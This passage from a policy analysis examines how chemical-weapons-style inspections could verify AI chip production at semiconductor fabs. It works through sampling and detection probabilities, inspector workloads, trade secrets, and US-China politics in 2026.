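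They would not have to examine every wafer. Baker gives a formula for how many items inspectors must check at random to have a given chance of finding a forbidden one:

number to check = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here, p is the desired chance of finding at least one forbidden item, M is the number of forbidden items, and N is the total number of items. Suppose the invented fab has 60,000 wafers in production, stored in 2,400 carriers, and that 2,000 of the wafers, filling 80 carriers, are undeclared AI wafers labelled as phone processors. Inspectors would have to check a wafer from each of 68 carriers to have a 90 per cent chance of finding an undeclared one.

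If there were only 200 undeclared wafers, filling eight carriers, the formula would give a sample of nearly 700 carriers. That number is slightly too high because the formula allows for checking the same carrier twice, but the sampling would still be a lot of work for a team with four days. Inspectors would also need access to all 2,400 carriers, including any that the operator had moved to a storeroom.

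Sampling would catch cheating only if the operator had mislabelled wafers. If a fab that openly makes AI chips made more than it declared, every sample would match its records. To detect this, inspectors would have to compare the number of wafers in production with the declaration and trace finished wafers to customers.

To protect chip designs, the inspectorate could use a tool similar to the OPCW's restricted software for chemical samples. The tool would compare the circuits on a wafer with the declared design and report only whether they match. Someone would have to develop it, and both the fab and the inspectors would have to trust it.

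A facility agreement could settle many of these questions before the first visit. It could specify which rooms inspectors may enter, how they should dress to avoid contaminating the cleanroom, and which records they may read only on site. With a few dozen fabs, negotiating an agreement for each would be manageable.

### Reporting the results

The OPCW's report format would need little change. Inspectors would list the declared number of wafers for each product beside the number they had verified. If the company's records were too poor to determine whether an undeclared run had taken place, the inspectors would record an uncertainty.

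Deciding who would see the report is harder. The OPCW restricts access to its reports, but the draft by Scher and colleagues would require the technical body to give the United States and China everything it received or produced, unfiltered. Both countries could then check its conclusions. However, a Taiwanese or South Korean chipmaker would have to accept that two foreign governments, each with its own chip companies, could read whatever the inspectors wrote down.

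Inconclusive inspections could also have more serious consequences than under the Convention, where a chemical plant can keep operating after inspectors record an uncertainty. Under the draft treaty, a fab would have to stop making AI chips if the technical body could not adequately monitor it. That would give the company a strong reason to keep good records. It would also give the inspectorate power over a very expensive factory, so governments would probably want a quick way to appeal.

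### How many inspectors would it take?

The number of advanced fabs is uncertain, partly because it depends on what counts as advanced. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants support TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which they say produces most AI chips. Baker found that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the Chinese company SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern fabs, or at most 76 in total. But those figures date from 2020 to 2022, include fabs that are not at the cutting edge and leave out other chipmakers.

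Thirty is therefore a planning assumption, not a count of the world's advanced fabs in 2026. OPCW inspections of Schedule 2 sites took an average of 18 inspector-days each in 2024. At that rate, inspecting 30 fabs four times a year would take 30 × 4 × 18 = 2,160 inspector-days, close to the 2,223 that all the OPCW's industry inspections took in 2024.

| Fabs | Visits to each fab per year | Inspections per year | Inspector-days per year |
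|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 216 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 540 |
| 30 | 4 | 120 | 2,160 |
| 30 | 12 | 360 | 6,480 |
| 76 | 4 | 304 | 5,472 |

Even the largest programme in the table would involve far fewer inspections than the IAEA carries out. Baker puts the IAEA's total at 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. The inspectorate could therefore visit every advanced fab, even if there were more than twice as many as assumed.

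However, 18 inspector-days may not be enough for a fab. A Schedule 2 inspection often focuses on one plant and a few chemicals, while the hypothetical fab has 60,000 wafers in production. The IAEA's most thorough inspections take much longer. According to a source Baker quotes, checking the entire stock of nuclear material at a large site can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, or up to 140 inspector-days.

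If each fab received one inspection on that scale and three ordinary visits a year, thirty fabs would require 3,720 to 5,820 inspector-days, roughly 1.7 to 2.6 times the OPCW's total for industry in 2024. That would still be affordable for an agreement among major powers. Expanding to other parts of the supply chain might cost more, because memory factories and packaging plants would add sites and inspectors would also have to follow chips to data centres.

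Interrupting a fab's production could cost far more than employing the inspectors. Baker reports that full stock checks at nuclear sites usually require a shutdown. When estimating the cost of chip inspections, Baker assumed that inspectors could verify a fab's output without halting production, and warned that costs could otherwise be much higher. The inspectorate would therefore have good reason to rely on records and small samples during most visits.

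### The odds of arriving during an undeclared run

Wafers take a long time to make, which helps inspectors. A chemical company can make a small batch quickly, but a fab cannot finish a wafer much faster by making only a few. Even if it started 200 undeclared wafers on the same day, they would remain in the building for weeks or months. The calculation below assumes 90 days from the start of the run until the last wafer leaves.

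A visit on a random day of the year has a 90 in 365 chance, or about 25 per cent, of falling during the 90-day run. The chance that four independent visits all miss the run is (1 − 90/365)^4, or about 32 per cent, so the chance that at least one falls during it is about 68 per cent. A single random visit has only about a 2 per cent chance of falling during a seven-day chemical batch.

The general formula for a run of d days and n visits a year is 1 − (1 − d/365)^n. Production times vary, so the table includes shorter and longer runs.

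| Length of run | 1 visit a year | 2 visits | 4 visits | 12 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2% | 4% | 7% | 21% |
| 30 days | 8% | 16% | 29% | 64% |
| 60 days | 16% | 30% | 51% | 88% |
| 90 days | 25% | 43% | 68% | 97% |
| 180 days | 49% | 74% | 93% | More than 99% |

Inspectors would be more likely to catch a production run at a fab than at a chemical plant because fab runs are longer and visits would be more frequent. Both differences matter, since four visits a year would still have only a 7 per cent chance of coinciding with a seven-day batch, and a single visit would usually miss a 90-day run. The 2 per cent figure for chemicals also overstates the OPCW's chances, because it assumes a visit every year. An average OCPF is visited once every 32 years, so the chance that an inspector would arrive during a particular seven-day batch is about one in 1,700.

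The 68 per cent figure depends on the dates being random, the notice being too short to hide the run and inspectors always recognising it. The last assumption is probably the weakest. The chance of catching an undeclared run would fall to 41 per cent if inspectors recognised it on only half of the visits that coincided with it, and to less than 10 per cent if they recognised it on one such visit in ten.

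Repeated cheating would be riskier. With a 50 per cent chance of recognition on each visit, a fab that carried out one 90-day run a year for five years would have a 93 per cent chance of being caught. At the same recognition rate, an average OCPF that cheated continuously for five years would have only a 7.5 per cent chance of being caught.

Records could improve these odds by letting inspectors detect a run after it had ended. If wafer records and tool logs still revealed the run 90 days later, the period for detection would double to 180 days. At least one of four visits would then have a 93 per cent chance of falling within that period. The operator could shorten it by deleting or falsifying records, but would have to keep all the records consistent with one another.

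Chemical residues can also reveal a seven-day batch after it ends. If traces remained detectable in pipes and seals for 60 days, one random visit would have an 18 per cent chance of arriving in time to find evidence, compared with 2 per cent if it had to take place during the batch. But inspectors would have to take samples, which the OPCW rarely does. Fabs might leave physical evidence too, such as scrapped wafers or the masks for an undeclared design. However, Baker sees no obvious equivalent in AI of the particles that uranium enrichment scatters, which inspectors can detect some distance from the equipment.

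A fixed number of visits would create a different weakness, because after the fourth inspection of the year the operator would know that no more were coming until January. If the four dates were random, the last would fall in mid-October on average, leaving about ten weeks with no risk of a routine visit. The operator could start a run then and nearly finish it before inspections resumed.

The inspectorate could avoid this by giving every day the same small chance of a visit, 4 in 365, regardless of how many had already taken place. A fab would still receive four visits a year on average, but it would get two in some years and seven in others. The chance of at least one visit during a 90-day run would fall from 68 to 63 per cent, but the operator could never be sure that inspectors had finished for the year. Governments would have to accept a budget that varied a little from year to year,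 and companies would have to accept that one inspection could follow another within days.

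## Where does the comparison between chemical plants and fabs fail?

The comparison is weakest in what inspectors would look for. Inspectors who find a nerve agent in a pesticide plant have found a violation, but an undeclared AI chip may be identical to the declared chips beside it, and the only violation may be that the fab didn't count it. Fabs also differ from chemical plants in how valuable their secrets are, how many companies are involved and how quickly their products change. A carefully drafted agreement could ease several of these problems, but the drafting would not give chipmakers a reason to agree to inspections.

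### When a forbidden chip looks like a permitted one

Whether inspectors could learn anything from testing a chip depends on what the agreement forbids. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives examples of rules that fab inspections might check: a maximum number of chips and a list of authorised designs. Wasil and colleagues add a requirement that chips contain built-in controls, which inspectors could look for in chips sampled partway through production. An agreement might also restrict who can buy the chips.

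| What the agreement forbids | What makes a chip a violation | What testing the chip would show |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised designs | Its circuits | Whether it breaks the rule |
| Chips without the required controls | A missing or altered component | Whether it breaks the rule |
| Production above a limit | The number already made | Nothing |
| Sales to certain customers | Where it goes after leaving the fab | Nothing |

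The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the two carried different warhead configurations, so inspectors could tell them apart with physical measurements. A similar approach could catch an AI chip that a fab had labelled as a phone processor, but not an extra chip of a declared design, because it would be identical to the declared chips inside and out.

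A better answer, proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), is for manufacturers to register each high-performance chip and give it a cryptographic identifier. A working AI chip missing from the register would then be a violation wherever inspectors found it, much like a Schedule 1 chemical at a pesticide plant. But a cheating fab would not register its extra chips, so inspectors would probably have to find them in a data centre, the kind of search that Scher and Thiergart hoped to avoid.

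Rules on who may buy chips can be broken even when a fab reports everything correctly. Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs* (2026) reports that Nvidia processors have continued to reach Chinese buyers through alleged smuggling networks in Southeast Asia, despite American export restrictions. The fab could have declared every one of those chips, so inspectors would have to track chips after they left the fab to detect such violations.

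### Counting every chip

Four visits of four days each would put inspectors in a fab for 16 days a year. For the other 349 days, they would depend on the company's records. Inspectors may be able to catch a long undeclared run in progress this way, but they could not confirm that the fab made 3 million AI chips rather than 3.1 million.

Chips are easier to count than chemicals in one respect. Wafers are separate objects, so inspectors don't have to allow for inaccurate tank gauges or liquid left in pipes. But the number of working chips on each wafer varies, and a fab could use that variation to hide production.

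The invented fab in the earlier example gets 50 working AI chips from each of 60,000 wafers. If it reported 49 per wafer and claimed that the fiftieth was faulty, it could hide 60,000 chips a year without making any undeclared wafers. That number is within the range Baker used for a serious violation. Cameras counting wafers at the door would not detect this. Inspectors would have to watch the tests that separate working chips from faulty ones, or account for every reject.

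Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that chipmakers log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, which regulators and international teams would compare with factory output and shipping data. Such a ledger stops a company from changing an entry later, but the company can still leave a batch out, so someone still has to watch the wafers themselves.

All this points to continuous monitoring, with instruments or resident inspectors recording what enters and leaves the fab. Published proposals already lean towards tracking chips over inspecting fabs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and classified six as including some way of tracking chip production, but only three as including fab inspections.

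Permanent monitoring can be hard to sustain. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) let American and Soviet inspectors stay at certain sites around the clock and check every vehicle large enough to carry a restricted item. Its successor, New START, dropped permanent monitoring at missile factories. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cost and greater trust between the two countries may explain the change. Such trust would be a poor reason to leave fabs unmonitored under a US-China agreement. Cost matters less if cameras and sensors can do most of the monitoring.

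### What the arms control data show

In June 2026, Uppsala University published an analysis of how earlier treaties had arranged their inspections. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used the university's Alva Myrdal Centre database, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They reported three main findings:

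- Countries in two-party treaties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organisation 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for two-party treaties.
- Only two-party treaties protected countries' use of their own satellites and other intelligence tools. The database contains ten clauses against interfering with these tools and seven against hiding things from them.
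- International organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

They conclude from this that an AI treaty with many members would need a new inspectorate. They would model its institutional design on the OPCW's, especially in how it involves industry, but would put continuous monitoring first. A global network would collect data on electricity use, semiconductor exports and cloud computing, along with information that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit important sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked wrong or a government asked for a visit.

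Unusual data could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. This could overcome the reluctance that has left the Convention's challenge inspections unused.

The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint, and it describes what negotiators agreed to, not which methods detected violations. The proposed network would also be better at finding data centres than at checking fabs. A fab's electricity bill might show that it was busy, but not which chips it was making.

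Triggering inspections automatically when records don't match would require much cleaner data than the OPCW has. If each of the 567 mismatched chemical transfers in 2023 had triggered a challenge inspection, the OPCW would have faced more than ten a week. A chip treaty could start with better records because it would cover far fewer producers. Its members would still have to agree beforehand on how large a discrepancy justified an inspection, and a government that knew the threshold could try to stay just below it.

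Andersson Sundén and colleagues also name three limits to the analogy with arms control. AI has both civilian and military uses, qualified inspectors could earn far more elsewhere, and the technology changes quickly.

On dual use, they contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips, which can train medical models or cyberweapons. This contrast makes the OPCW's job sound simpler than it is, since nearly all the commercial plants it inspects make lawful products. The difference would also matter more in a data centre, where inspectors might have to judge whether an AI model was dangerous, than in a fab, where they would mostly compare numbers.

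### Secrets that inspectors could see

Chipmakers would find it harder than chemical companies to protect trade secrets during inspections. A thiodiglycol maker can cover a temperature display and the labels on its catalyst drums, but a whole production floor would be harder to cover, and a knowledgeable visitor could learn from it which machines a chipmaker uses, how many it has and how wafers move between them. Inspectors checking for an undeclared run would also need the logs that record the company's settings and yields.

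These secrets are also unusually valuable, because so few companies can make the most advanced chips. TSMC guards control of its factories closely. In October 2026, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, discussed a possible partnership in Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, and insisted that "the fab has got to be run by TSMC". His remark was about operating a fab, but a company that insists on this control with a business partner is unlikely to welcome inspections by engineers from rival countries.

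Inspectors could avoid seeing many of a fab's secrets by staying outside, as the monitors at American and Soviet missile plants did, and counting wafer carriers at the exits. But they could not tell whether a carrier held phone processors or AI chips, or how many of the chips worked. An agreement could combine permanent monitors at the exits with occasional visits inside by a few inspectors whom the company and the other governments had accepted.

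Governments may also allow more transparency under an AI agreement if they think the risks are serious enough, as Wasil and colleagues expect. Concern about commercial secrets helped defeat the biological weapons protocol, but it did not prevent the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### A few companies and a few governments

There are so few advanced fabs that inspectors could visit all of them, but each country's refusal would leave a much larger gap than in the chemical industry. If a country with 200 of the 4,441 "other chemical production facilities" that the OPCW can inspect stopped admitting inspectors, more than 95 per cent would still be open to inspection. TSMC dominates advanced chip production, so an agreement without Taiwan would miss most of the output it was meant to count.

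TSMC is building more fabs in the United States. By the early 2030s, it expects to have 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips there, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* (2026). A fab verification agreement would then depend less on Taiwan and more on Washington.

The same concentration would let members of an agreement deny equipment to a fab that refused inspectors. Besides ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, Koopmanschap and Barten point to high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make, and to the advanced packaging used in leading AI chips, which TSMC dominates. Like Scher and colleagues, they would halt production at any fab that inspectors could not track.

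Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether these measures are technically feasible, not the legal, commercial and political obstacles, which could be severe. Halting TSMC's advanced production would also cut off chips for phones and other ordinary products, so a threat to do so might not be believable.

This leverage may not last, either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that China is investing in its own chip industry to end its dependence on foreign suppliers. It also cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's development. The Chemical Weapons Convention faces less of this problem because it never relied on a handful of suppliers.

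### Rules that go out of date

States Parties first changed the Convention's Schedules in November 2019, more than 22 years after the treaty entered into force, when they added the Novichok nerve agents. They adopted the change almost 21 months after the attack in Salisbury, and it took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* puts the delay at almost 17 months, which is too short by either measure. About six months of the 27 came from Article XV, under which a change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies governments of its approval.

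An agreement that named particular chips could not wait 27 months for an amendment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so companies might have moved on to another generation of chips by then.

One explanation for why the Convention's rules have lasted is that chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed, but this may give too much credit to the Schedules, its lists of controlled chemicals. Modern Diplomacy describes an experiment in which researchers used MegaSyn, an AI system built for drug discovery, to generate more than 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. No committee could list chemicals that fast. The Convention can still cover new chemicals because its ban does not depend on the Schedules.

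A fab agreement that covered factories by capability would not have to name particular chips either. It would still need a definition of an AI chip for the declarations, and a technical body could update the figures in that definition. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change computing thresholds without full approval from Parliament.

Governments may not want to give an international body that power, but keeping it has risks too. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, update their lists by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has used this rule to block changes.

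The number of chips needed for a serious violation may also keep falling, a problem that new definitions would not solve. A tonne of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1997, but as developers find more efficient methods, they can train an equally capable AI model with less computing power.

Suppose a violation takes 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year, a rate invented for illustration. After three years, it would take 12,500 chips. At 50 chips per wafer, that is 250 wafers, or ten carriers. Inspectors would have to count more precisely each year to provide the same assurance.

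Koopmanschap and Barten think production tracking would withstand this trend better than searches for hidden data centres, because it follows every new chip no matter how many chips a violation requires. Chips that left the factories before tracking began would remain a problem.

### Finding the inspectors

OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior machine learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

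The pay gap is less of an obstacle for fabs than these figures suggest. Fab inspectors would need to understand chip production, not how to train AI models, and few would be needed. The earlier plan for 30 fabs with four visits a year required 2,160 inspector-days, which 22 inspectors could cover if each spent 100 days a year on site. Paying them $500,000 each would cost $11 million, a small fraction of the OPCW's yearly budget. Permanent monitoring would take more people, but many of them could be technicians.

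Independent inspectors could be harder to find for fabs than for chemical plants. Most people who know how an advanced fab works learned it at one of a few companies, and may want to go back. A former Samsung engineer inspecting TSMC would be well placed to spot false records, but also to recognise useful trade secrets. The inspectorate could recruit retired engineers or people from equipment suppliers, and ban inspectors from working for chipmakers for some years after they leave. It would probably have to pay them for this.

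### Does OPCW verification make covert programmes hard to hide?

Al Ramiah and colleagues claim that the OPCW's combination of inspections, sampling and data checks makes it difficult for states to keep chemical weapons programmes hidden. They cite no source, and the record does not support the claim, since Syria hid parts of its programme for more than a decade despite inspectors' suspicions. They also list challenge inspections among the OPCW's tools but do not mention that governments have not used them.

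It does acknowledge that the OPCW has difficulty with powerful or uncooperative governments. This is a large exception, because those governments are the most likely to run a covert programme. The more modest claim that routine inspections create some risk of discovery at declared plants would be easier to defend.

In other fields, the first warning has often come from people other than inspectors. Wasil and colleagues report that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, which IAEA inspectors then investigated, and that defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. An inspectorate for fabs would need a way to receive such tips and the right to investigate them.

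Secret fabs may also be hard to hide because of their size and complexity. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this currently makes it impossible to build a covert fab for leading AI chips. But a fab's size and complexity would not help inspectors detect an undeclared run inside a fab they already knew about.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no government appears to have publicly proposed or rejected international inspections of chip fabs. The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but their talks have covered other subjects. In September, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

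US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. The two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel was not yet working a few days later (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

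President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. But Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

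A treaty that sent foreign inspectors into American fabs would be hard to reconcile with Trump's stated position. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, 2026). He did not mention fabs, however, and he might see a deal with China differently from regulation by a global body.

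Governments are tightening control over who gets chips and chipmaking technology. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft and smuggling. China objected to such closed groupings. The ten signatories VOA listed did not include Taiwan, home to TSMC, or the Netherlands, home to ASML. Taiwan plans to criminalise unauthorised exports of restricted AI hardware to China. These measures could produce records useful to inspectors, but they are also designed to keep technology away from China, and an agreement on fabs would need China as a member.

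In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 opinion article, Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time. They note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The Convention's declarations depend on national laws that make companies report, so a fab agreement would need new legislation before inspectors had declarations to check.

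### Do chipmakers have the chemical industry's reasons to agree?

TSMC, Samsung and Intel do not appear to have said publicly whether they would accept treaty inspectors. Given their interests, they would probably be harder to persuade than the chemical companies were.

Chemical companies supported a ban on weapons they no longer made, whereas a fab agreement could restrict one of chipmakers' most profitable products. TSMC's revenue rose 51 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and it forecast growth of 61 per cent for the fourth, amid strong demand for AI chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows a yearly production limit. Chipmakers would have less to fear from an agreement that counted chips without limiting production.

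Chipmakers also have less reason to worry about their reputation than chemical companies did, because they have faced no scandal like the one over Iraq's chemical weapons. If an AI system caused a disaster, the public would probably blame its developer before the company that made the chips. That could change if investigators traced the chips to an undeclared production run.

Trade restrictions could give companies and governments a stronger motive to join a fab agreement than they did for chemicals. The Convention's trade ban affects only a small part of the chemical industry. If members of a fab agreement refused to supply EUV machines to fabs outside it, they would threaten the whole business of any company that depended on those machines. The equipment makers' home governments would have to agree to this, and the makers would lose sales.

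The chemical industry also wanted broad inspections so that its competitors would share the burden. TSMC would have less reason to want them, because its fabs would receive much of the inspectors' attention however widely the rules applied.

Governments could press chipmakers to accept inspections anyway. In January 2026, Taiwan agreed that its technology companies would invest at least $250 billion in American production in return for lower tariffs. The US Commerce Secretary threatened 100 per cent tariffs on Taiwanese chipmakers that did not build in the United States. TSMC's planned US investment was $165 billion at the time and had reached $265 billion by October. Admitting inspectors would cost far less, though it would put more secrets at risk. So far, the US government has used such pressure to bring factories to the United States, not to open them to international inspection.
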